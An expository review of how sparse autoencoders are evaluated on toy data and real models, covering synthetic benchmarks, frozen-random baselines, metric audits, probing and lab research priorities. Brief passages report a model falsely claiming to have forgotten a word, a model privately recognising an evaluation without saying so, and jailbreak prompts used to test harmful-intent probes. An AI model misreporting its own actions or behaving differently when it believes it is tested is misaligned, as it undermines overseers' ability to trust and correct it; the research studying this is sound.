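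The other data source worked much better. The researchers used an SAE's reconstructions of real activations as the synthetic data. Each synthetic activation was therefore a known sum of latents, and the latents occurred in the combinations found in text. The researchers removed some latents to simulate missing features, and added noise to the activations and to the reconstructions to simulate the other two sources of error. The results resembled those for real SAEs, and the estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts added.

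This shows that the three sources are enough to produce the pattern, and that the method can distinguish them fairly well. But the researchers chose the noise by hand, so the match doesn't establish what the dense part of a real activation is. It could be noise, or concepts with a curved or otherwise nonlinear structure.

### Choosing a toy's settings

Researchers who use an earlier SAE's reconstructions also don't have to choose how often features fire and which occur together. But the ground truth is then whatever that SAE learned. If it absorbed one concept into another, the mixture counts as a "true" feature, and new SAEs score better if they learn the same mixture.

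Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated SynthSAEBench from scratch and had to choose every setting. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, or how correlated, hierarchical or overlapping they should be. Their choices had several different bases:

| Setting | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of activations | 28 on average | Measured in layer 10 of Pythia-160M |
| Frequencies | Power law | Concept frequencies in natural data |
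| Number of features | 16,384 | Compromise between scale and speed |
| Overlap with nearest neighbour | About 0.15 | Estimate for a billion features in Gemma-2-2B |

With a million features, the generator would be about 40 times slower.

Synthetic activations can match a measurement of real ones under different settings. For example, with 34 nearly perpendicular features active, each with a strength of about 4.8, an activation has a length of $\sqrt{34} \times 4.8 \approx 28$. A hundred features with a strength of 2.8 would give the same length. Even an exact measurement of the overlap wouldn't be enough to work out the number of features, because the overlap barely depends on that number. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap would be roughly 0.11 for a million random directions and 0.15 for a trillion.

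Other properties are easier to measure and to copy in synthetic data. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in many networks, especially in biology and vision, a few dimensions of the activation have large values on every input. The strength of this effect predicts what share of a sparse autoencoder's latents never fire, which can be 50–95%. SynthSAEBench adds a constant offset to every activation, but the offset's length is only 0.5.

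Researchers can check whether their results depend on the settings that nobody can measure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of random factors behind SynthSAEBench's correlations from 1 to 100 and found almost no effect, so a wrong value should make little difference. The number of features and their frequencies need more care, because changing them changed which SAE design scored best in Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests.

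## Scoring recovery on real models without ground truth

Even if toy data closely matched real activations, researchers would have to check SAEs on real models, using substitutes for ground truth. They compare latents with human labels, predict labels from a few latents, use a language model to describe what a latent responds to, or edit latents and see how the model's output changes. Each substitute makes assumptions about the model's concepts, some much safer than others.

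### Class labels as concepts

Hindupur and colleagues used labels to extend their cluster and grammar experiments to photographs. They ran about 1,500 images from each of Imagenette's ten classes through DINOv2, which computes 261 activations per image, mostly for small patches. They trained one SAE of each design, each with 200 latents, and looked for the latents that best detected each class.

SpaDE had the best latents in every class, with an F1 of 1 for tench, English springer (a breed of dog), French horn and gas pump. The scores of the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs varied by class. In the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, many latents for different classes fired together, whereas in SpaDE only certain pairs did.

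An F1 of 1 is hard to get by accident, so SpaDE did isolate these four classes. A low score is much harder to interpret. SpaDE also had latents for fins, hands, dogs' ears, church windows and the foreground of an image, which all look like reasonable concepts. If fins cover 5% of the patches in photographs of tench, a perfect fin latent, scored patch by patch as a detector of tench, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.05, so its F1 is about 0.10. If the foreground covers half of every image, a perfect foreground latent gets 0.17. An SAE that split images into such parts could be more informative than one with a latent per class, but it would score worse.

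A latent can also match a label for the wrong reason. Anglers often hold up their catch in photos, so a latent for hands might look like a tench detector.

A class label is a fair test of whether an SAE can isolate a distinction that the model is known to encode, but not of how many of the model's concepts the SAE found. Ten labels could account for only a few of the 200 latents, and because each photograph has just one label, the experiment again covers only concepts that never occur together. The SAEs were also unusually small. They had fewer latents than the 768 dimensions of DINOv2's activations, too few for each concept to have its own latent if the concepts were in superposition.

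### Three tests for language models

The three other substitutes are all part of SAEBench, the standard test suite.

| Test | Procedure | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Pick the latents that differ most between texts with and without a labelled property, and predict the label from those latents alone | The model represents the property with only a few concepts |
| Automated interpretation | One language model describes a latent from texts on which it fires strongly, and another uses the description to predict where else it fires | A latent that is easy to describe is one of the model's concepts |
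| Causal editing | Copy some latent values from one entity to another, and check which facts about it change | The model stores the facts that people distinguish as separate concepts |

Sparse probing and automated interpretation use only the latents' values, not the decoder, so they can measure activation recovery but not direction recovery. Automated interpretation also can't detect missing concepts, so an SAE whose latents all responded to punctuation could get a perfect score.

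The editing test, RAVEL, starts from a statement such as "Paris is in France". It learns which latent values to copy from "Tokyo" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, so it scores 0.5.

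Automated interpretation usually reports an average over latents, which gives every latent equal weight, however little it contributes. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested how this affects scores in more than 600 SAEs. They gave a language model a latent's description and three texts on which the latent's activation was low, medium and high, and asked it to rank the texts by activation. The ranking was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest share of total activation and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The difference is small and did not appear for JumpReLU or Gated SAEs, but it means the average slightly overstates how well descriptions work for the latents that contribute most.

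Their ordering task is also stricter than yes-or-no scoring of whether a latent fires. On 80 synthetic features, they compared each correct description with one that swapped the high and medium activations. The correct description scored higher for all 80 features on the ordering task, but for at most 22 with yes-or-no scoring.

A good description of when each latent fires can miss duplication between latents. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one latent for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose". The two rarely fired together, but their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction had nearly the same effect on the model's output.

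### SAEs with frozen random parts

If these tests measure what an SAE has learned, an SAE that was prevented from learning should do badly. Korznikov and colleagues, who had shown on toy data that SAEs can reconstruct well without recovering features, applied this check to real activations. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 on Llama-3-8B, along with three handicapped versions:

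- *Frozen decoder*: the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder directions stay random, so the SAE learns only its firing thresholds and its decoder.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the best SAE with random parts scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Taken at face value, these scores mean the tests can hardly distinguish the two kinds of SAE.

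But no single handicapped version achieved all three scores. The probing score came from a version with a frozen decoder, and the editing score from one with a soft-frozen decoder. The versions did worse on tests that use the frozen part. Probing doesn't use the decoder, so freezing the decoder barely affected the probing score. Freezing the encoder reduced it to 0.64, and only about 30% of that SAE's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Editing uses the decoder, and freezing it reduced the editing score to about 0.55, close to the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would score.

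So the near-match on editing depends on the soft-frozen decoder, which is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it, which training can choose freely. A learned component of 0.6 is far above the 0.10 or so that the best of 73,728 random directions reaches by chance in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

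Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has a chance below $10^{-315}$ of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction. The soft-frozen SAE therefore can't represent most concepts accurately, but its directions may still contain something learned. Their results with tighter limits help to distinguish inaccurate directions from unlearned ones. The table gives scores for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, all started from evenly distributed random directions.

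| Decoder's cosine with its start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| At least 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| At least 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Exactly 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Explained variance and the editing score drop most in the last step, when the learned component disappears completely. A learned component of 0.31 is enough for most of the editing score, so the soft-frozen SAE is a poor example of an SAE that learned nothing.

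The random component still matters. At a cosine of 0.8, the random component makes up 64% of a direction's squared length, yet the SAE explains 79% of the variance. The encoder must be selecting latents whose random parts happen to fit the activation or cancel each other out.

Despite the objection, the paper still supports a narrower conclusion, that high scores on these tests don't guarantee that an SAE's directions are right. Even with a lucky start, a soft-frozen direction can reach a cosine of only about 0.68 with a typical concept, below the 0.8 that the researchers counted as recovery on toy data. An SAE with such inaccurate directions did as well on editing as an unrestricted one, and almost as well on interpretability.

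The claim that the handicapped versions "match" trained SAEs is too strong. With three training runs per version, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The gap on Gemma was also larger when the probe could use five latents, with trained SAEs scoring 0.85 and the handicapped versions 0.80.

On Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored only about 0.53 on the editing test, barely above the score for doing nothing. One handicapped SAE still scored 0.485, although its explained variance was 0 and its probing results were at chance. Near-equal editing scores on this layer therefore reflect the test's limits rather than the quality of the SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a verdict on SAEs, and the evidence supports little beyond that criticism.

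### Random networks and different seeds

Another check is to train an SAE as usual, but on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. As Korznikov and colleagues note, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that these SAEs also yield interpretable features. A random transformer's activations still depend on the words in its input, so a latent can respond to one word or a group of words, which makes it easy to describe. An easily described latent may therefore reflect the text more than anything the model computes.

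Labels that depend on a computation are harder to match with SAEs on a random network. In the board-game tests of Karvonen and colleagues, such SAEs reconstructed almost nothing of the chess board, presumably because working out the pieces' positions from a list of moves takes some computation. Properties that can't be determined from individual words should make better tests for language models too.

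A different approach compares SAEs with each other. If the data have one correct dictionary, two SAEs trained from different random seeds should both find it. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30% for latents shared between seeds looks bad for SAEs by this standard. But the standard assumes that the SAE has room for every concept. Suppose that a model has $N$ equally common concepts and that each SAE correctly learns a random selection of $L$ of them. The expected share of latents that reappear in a second SAE is

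$$\frac{L}{N}.$$

With 131,000 latents, a 30% overlap would then be consistent with about 437,000 concepts and no wrong latents. This is an extreme case, because SAEs are more likely to learn frequent concepts and so should overlap more than random selections do. But it shows that a latent found by only one SAE isn't necessarily wrong. The low overlap does mean that the latents of a single SAE can't be treated as the complete list of a model's concepts.

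The frozen-decoder experiments suggest a less favourable explanation. After 10% of training, one of Korznikov and colleagues' unrestricted SAEs already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but its decoder directions still had a cosine of around 0.8 with their random starts. If two SAEs had learned the same component $u$ for a concept but kept different random starts, their directions would have a cosine of only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, and any matching procedure would probably count them as different latents. This would be consistent with Liu's finding that agreement between seeds keeps improving long after reconstruction has levelled off.

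### An audit of the metrics

Researchers can check these tests on toy data, where the right answer is known. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven sparsity levels. He built synthetic versions of several SAEBench metrics and checked whether they ranked the SAEs in order of how well the SAEs recovered the true features.

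Besides sparse probing, he tested two metrics that remove latents and measure the effect. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. It then removes the latents that matter most to one probe and checks whether that probe's accuracy falls more than the others'. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are male, and checks whether removing the latents for gender reduces the probe's bias.

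The table gives each metric's rank correlation with the MCC, which measures how well the SAE's directions match the true ones. A perfect metric would have a correlation of 1. Sparse probing used 1, 4 or 16 latents, and the other two metrics removed 10, 100 or 500.

| Metric | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
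| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks true recovery reasonably well, at least when it uses few latents. It is worse at distinguishing between SAEs that are fairly good. When probes used 16 latents, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, although the SAEs' MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also doesn't penalise a latent for firing too often, since the probe can use a different threshold.

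At its standard setting of 10 latents, TPP has no relationship with the MCC. At larger settings the correlation is positive, but it is even higher when the test uses features so rare that the SAE isn't expected to learn them. TPP must therefore partly measure something other than recovery.

Chanin constructed a perfect SAE from the 4,096 most frequent true features and their exact strengths. At its standard setting, which also removes 10 latents, SCR ranked this SAE below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although SCR otherwise looks acceptable at that setting. One possible reason for the low rank is that a perfect SAE has a single latent for the unwanted concept, so removing ten latents also removes nine that stand for other things. This might hurt a less perfect SAE less. When SCR removes 500 latents, better SAEs tend to score worse.

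The results on Gemma-2-2B support the same conclusion. With 500 latents removed, TPP and SCR scores fell over the course of training, as if training made the SAE worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

He also measured how much the scores vary when the SAE stays the same. He ran each evaluation five times, with different seeds, on one public SAE with about 65,000 latents. In single runs of sparse probing with one latent, two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE and their frozen decoder differed by only 0.03. They averaged over three training runs, which reduces the noise, but their baselines may have done so well on probing partly because the test is still too noisy to detect moderate differences. A newer version of the probing test, called sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five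 and can reliably detect a difference of 0.004.

Small improvements are harder still to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in the number of nested dictionaries, using three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL's overall score and two settings of sae-probes. On several of the remaining measures, a different variant scored best with each seed.

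This is a serious obstacle to applying findings from toy data to real models. A change to an SAE that slightly improves recovery on toy data may also help on a language model, even if no test can show it. Chanin's failure to confirm the gains Claude found on SynthSAEBench is therefore only weak evidence that those gains were specific to synthetic data.

The audit could not check automated interpretation or RAVEL against true features, because synthetic activations come with no text to describe and no model to edit. It also tested metrics only on data in which every concept is a single direction. Chanin included targets that combine several features, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", to imitate human concepts that don't match the model's, and sparse probing still tracked recovery. But if real concepts are curved or need several dimensions, a metric that did well in the audit could still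 be misleading.

### Annotated photographs and edited images

Labels become more useful if researchers can also change the labelled property and see whether the latent responds. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) did this with two sets of photographs. One set shows birds, labelled with 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and the other shows everyday scenes, labelled with 80 kinds of object. Unlike Imagenette's classes, many of these labels can apply to the same image. The researchers trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the CLIP and DINOv2 activations that summarise a whole image.

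The researchers first matched each attribute to a small group of latents, usually up to three. Their procedure picks the latent that best fits the label, sets aside the images it accounts for, and then picks the latent that best fits the rest. The group counts as active if any member fires, and its F1 against the label is the matching score. Groups scored higher than single latents, but all the SAEs scored well below supervised linear probes. Random SAEs also scored higher when the procedure had more latents to choose from, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

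For the second test, they used an image generator to change a single attribute of a bird, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. This gave them 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Their perturbation score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the share of edits that switch on the group for an attribute, minus the share that switch it off. One $\Delta$ covers the attribute that the edit adds and the other the attribute that it removes. If the group for "spotted" switches on in 40% of the edits that add spots, the group for "solid" switches off in 30% of them, and neither ever changes the wrong way, the score is 0.7.

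Both scores fell sharply for an untrained SAE, and the perturbation score fell almost to zero. Three measures from earlier work did not pass this check consistently, and one gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. This check is easier to pass than the one Korznikov and colleagues used, because every weight in the untrained SAE was random. Klotz and colleagues did not test SAEs in which only one part was frozen.

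The two scores did not always agree. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's activations for birds, the matching score rose until the SAE had 2,048 latents, while the perturbation score peaked at a much smaller size and then fell steeply. Larger SAEs had latents that fitted the labels better but responded less reliably when the attribute changed. On everyday scenes, a high matching score did not predict a high perturbation score. For example, one latent matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes in general, including one with no visible ball. It has the same weakness as the hypothetical latent that detects tench by the angler's hands, and this weakness would not have been detectable from labels alone.

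Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size, but that advice may not apply widely. The decline in larger SAEs was much milder on DINOv2 than on CLIP, and the bird collection has only about 6,000 training images, which is few for an SAE with thousands of latents.

The responses were also less selective than the perturbation score suggests. The researchers checked the groups for attributes that an edit was not supposed to change, and these groups switched on or off in 12% of cases for everyday scenes and 21% for birds. The researchers consider these rates low, but a group that switches in a fifth of such cases is not very precise, unless the image generator changed more than it should have. That is possible, since human reviewers rejected about 11% of a sample of bird edits that had passed an automatic check.

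Some of the apparent errors came from the labels. The group for "orange upperparts" responded most strongly to birds with orange plumage, but on three of the top four the orange was on the underside, so those three images counted as mistakes. The SAE may have found the concept "orange" correctly, and CLIP may not encode where on the bird the colour is. A probe that could tell birds with orange upperparts from birds with orange undersides would show that CLIP encodes the difference and that the SAE missed it.

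## What has carried over to production models

Most of the real activations discussed so far came from small or medium-sized open models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was offering to users at the time.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* used the original SAE design, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. These figures are weak evidence that the SAEs recovered the model's features, because Korznikov and colleagues' toy test showed that an SAE can explain this much variance and still miss most features.

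| Latents | Dead | Alive (approximate) | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

A latent counted as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. On Sharkey and colleagues' toy data, dead latents became more common once the dictionary was too large for the number of features. An oversized dictionary can't explain the dead latents in the Sonnet SAEs, because even the largest SAE lacked latents for many things Sonnet has learned. Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce the number of dead latents. Some latents may also look dead only because they fire rarely. A latent that fires once in 12 million tokens, for example, has a 43% chance of not firing in the sample.

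The last column shows feature splitting, in which several specific latents in a larger SAE replace one general latent. In toy models, this can happen because a larger dictionary has room for child concepts or because it cuts a curved manifold into smaller pieces. The splitting alone doesn't show which happened.

Latents with similar decoder directions usually had related meanings. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio were near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away. This fits Prieto and colleagues' bag-of-words toy model much better than the original toy model with independent features, in which neighbours are unrelated. The evidence is only loose support for the bag-of-words model, because absorption and a low L0 also make decoder directions more similar.

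### Which concepts get their own latent

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. To find out what determines whether a concept gets a latent, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They looked at the latents that fired most strongly on each word, had Sonnet describe them, and asked a person whether any description was specifically about that concept. They compared the results with how often each word occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data.

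Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones seldom did. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance was slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of alive latents}},$$

or roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens for the largest SAE. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves for all three SAEs nearly coincided.

Toy data had shown the same bias towards frequent features, because omitting a rare concept adds little to the reconstruction error. That reason should apply to any SAE. Zipf's law could also explain the size of the effect. Suppose the $n$th most common concept has frequency $c/n$, as the law states, and an SAE gives its $m$ latents to the $m$ most common concepts. The rarest concept with a latent then has frequency $c/m$, so doubling the number of latents halves the threshold, as in Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues suggest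 a connection to Zipf's law but call the idea speculative.

If the idea is right, the concept frequencies in SynthSAEBench are distributed unrealistically. They fall roughly as the inverse square root of rank, so an SAE would need four times as many latents to halve the frequency threshold. The recovery theorem of Peng and colleagues is far too conservative when frequencies follow Zipf's law, because the total frequency of the omitted concepts hardly falls as the dictionary grows, so the guarantee hardly extends to rarer concepts.

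The analysis can't show whether the SAE or Sonnet causes the bias. Their training data was very similar, so the same concepts were rare for both, and toy networks often drop rare features altogether. Sonnet can list the boroughs, so it stores them somewhere, but not necessarily with a direction for each in the middle layer. A missing latent also doesn't mean that the code has lost the concept, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

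By this rule, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens requires an SAE with about a billion alive latents. If the same share of latents died as in the largest SAE, nearly three billion would have to be trained. The researchers think they were probably orders of magnitude short of a complete list of concepts, and that finding every concept in every layer by this method would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did.

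### Precision without recall

Templeton and colleagues chose four latents and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well about 1,000 activations of each matched the latent's description. Strong activations nearly always matched, while weak ones often didn't. This tests precision. The researchers found recall much harder to measure, because it requires an unbiased sample of texts that contain the concept.

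The limited evidence on recall is an unfortunate gap, because absorption mainly damages recall. A latent for "starts with S" that misses "short" would still score very well on a test of precision. The best evidence on recall was a small check of the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Researchers have measured absorption in open models, but these results don't show how common it is in Sonnet.

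No one outside Anthropic can check this, because the model is proprietary and the paper withholds its size and the units on some plots. Without access to the activations, outsiders can't run the first-letter test for absorption, compare SAEs trained from different seeds, or train one with frozen random directions. If they also don't know the number of dimensions, they can't calculate how similar a random direction would be to a concept by chance. Readers can look at example texts for individual latents, but these help them judge precision more than recall.

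Templeton and colleagues considered superposition, the theory behind their method, useful, but wrote that "it still isn't that tested". They also thought that concepts with more than one dimension were quite plausible. Finding millions of latents in Sonnet doesn't do much to resolve this uncertainty, since an SAE trained on activations with some other structure would also return a list of directions.

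### Probing with latents on 113 datasets

If SAE latents match a model's concepts, they should help with practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are open, so outsiders can check the results, but they are probably much smaller than large laboratories' production models.

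For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They compared this with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They tested whether adding SAE probes to these five methods improved results when they chose the method for each task on separate validation data. This avoided favouring SAEs by trying many and reporting the one that did best on the test data.

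With plenty of training data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, where a short list of meaningful latents might prevent overfitting. They tried as few as two training examples, classes of very unequal size, and wrong labels on up to half the examples. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

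They also did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on the same text translated into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Sonnet did much better across languages. One case from each model isn't enough to tell whether the difference comes from model size, the SAE, or the fact that the bridge has a name.

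An earlier Anthropic report found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced a similar advantage when the SAE probe used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text and the ordinary probe used only the last token. SAE probes then won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. When the ordinary probe could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Probing scores rose only slightly across SAE designs released over about 14 months, and the trend was not statistically significant. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness. Toy data had already given good reason to expect this.

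### Detecting harmful intent

Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a safety task, detecting when a user is asking a model for help with something harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training examples. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless requests contained harmful text but asked only, for example, how many words it had.

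Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless variations that were not in the training data. The researchers hoped that a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents would not pick up accidental patterns and so would do better on these examples.

| Probe | Training data | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
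| One SAE latent | Could not fit the data | Much worse |
| About 20 SAE latents | Good fit | Distinctly worse |

The lack of real chat responses in the SAEs' original training data might explain part of the failure, but further training on chats closed only about half the gap. An ordinary linear probe also did significantly worse on new prompts when it used the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The SAE had therefore lost some of the relevant information, so the gap isn't only due to spreading the concept over too many latents.

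### Whether toy models foresaw the gap

The earliest toy test would have suggested the opposite, because the SAE recovered the toy features almost completely. Later tests predicted the result better. In the 2024 board-game tests by Karvonen and colleagues, single latents did far worse than linear probes and groups of latents did much better than single ones, as also happened with harmful intent. The toy model of absorption, from the same year, gave one reason why single latents might miss many examples.

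These tests did not predict the failures on new kinds of input. In toy experiments, researchers usually train and test an SAE on data from the same generator, so a latent that detects a concept only in English would look perfect if every input were in English. Researchers could easily simulate new kinds of input by changing which synthetic features occur together after training.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what the probing results imply about SAEs. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, argued in a comment on the DeepMind results that even a perfect SAE might not lead to probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues make a similar point and suggest testing it on models whose features are known. SynthSAEBench partly supports this argument, because supervised probes do so well there on common features that even a perfect dictionary could do little better.

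A perfect dictionary should at least match ordinary probes. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that he would have accepted a result slightly below ordinary probes, but that a large gap means the SAE lacks the right concepts. I can't refute a weaker version of this argument.

A probe on a single correct latent would have fitted the training data. Either the SAE failed to find the model's concept of harmful intent, or the model has no single concept of it and the ordinary probe combines several others. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

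### Finding concepts that nobody looked for

The strongest reason to use SAEs is that, unlike probes, they can find concepts nobody expected. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but it yields millions of candidate concepts, and a few prompts are often enough to find the relevant ones.

Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it replied that it had. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before that reply. When the researchers set this latent to twice its usual maximum, Sonnet instead revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget. The researchers say they might not have thought to look for this concept.

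They also built directions by subtracting activations on examples without a concept from activations on examples with it, using the same few examples that had identified each latent. They couldn't interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected. That comparison favours SAEs, because a probe normally has far more examples to learn from. In the forgetting case, a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer, and someone investigating deception might well have thought of honesty without an SAE.

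The open-model studies also found some support for this use. Latents helped Smith and colleagues notice accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a latent for punctuation led Kantamneni and colleagues to discover that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. An ordinary probe applied to a large collection of text then pointed to punctuation as well. So SAEs can suggest good hypotheses, but simpler methods may suggest the same ones.

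### Latents for reasoning

A latent found in this way still needs testing, because it may respond to something that accompanies the concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested latents that seem to represent reasoning. Earlier studies had found such latents by comparing step-by-step solutions with other text. But step-by-step solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "therefore", so the comparison would also pick out a latent that responds only to those words.

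For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 latents that best separated text with reasoning from text without it. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each latent into text without reasoning. This activated 45–90% of the latents, depending on the combination.

For the remaining candidates, a language model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated the latent, and reworded real reasoning so that the latent stopped firing. No latent passed all the tests. This second test is very strict, since even a good detector has exceptions that a thorough search could find. The insertion test is more convincing because it needed only a few words.

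The paper also offers a small mathematical model of why sparsity might favour such cues. It represents an activation during reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", and $g$ is random variation spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. Even if the dictionary contains all the right directions, an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$ sets any coordinate smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. The average squared length that survives from the second part is at most

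$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the cue's value falls only from 1 to 0.9. If the variation covers 900 directions, each of its coordinates is typically about 0.03, well below the cutoff of 0.1, and less than 0.3% of the variation's squared length remains.

This shows how a cue could survive while a richer concept disappears, but it assumes that reasoning has no sparse structure of its own. If each step of reasoning used a few strong concepts, the penalty would not remove them. The dictionary is also fixed, whereas trained SAEs often add directions for common patterns. The experiments therefore show that most of these latents respond to cues, but they don't show that this mechanism is the reason.

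### Where the laboratories stand in late 2026

Smith and colleagues announced in 2025 that they would give less priority to improving SAEs. They cited their own negative results and negative results on other tasks, but they planned to keep using SAEs as a tool and found the progress of Matryoshka SAEs encouraging. In December 2025, the DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader change from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on practical tasks.

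Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (3 December 2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate real cases of misbehaviour and the concern that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. These reasons concern urgency, so the change isn't in itself evidence that SAEs fail to recover concepts.

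Anthropic continues SAE research on a smaller scale. Its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 include a project on SAEs that work with averages over whole turns of a conversation. OpenAI's plans are less clear. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, about an acquisition or partnership.

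Some of Anthropic's newer tools describe activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to turn an activation into text, and another to rebuild the activation from that text. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as an evaluation without mentioning this in its output. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

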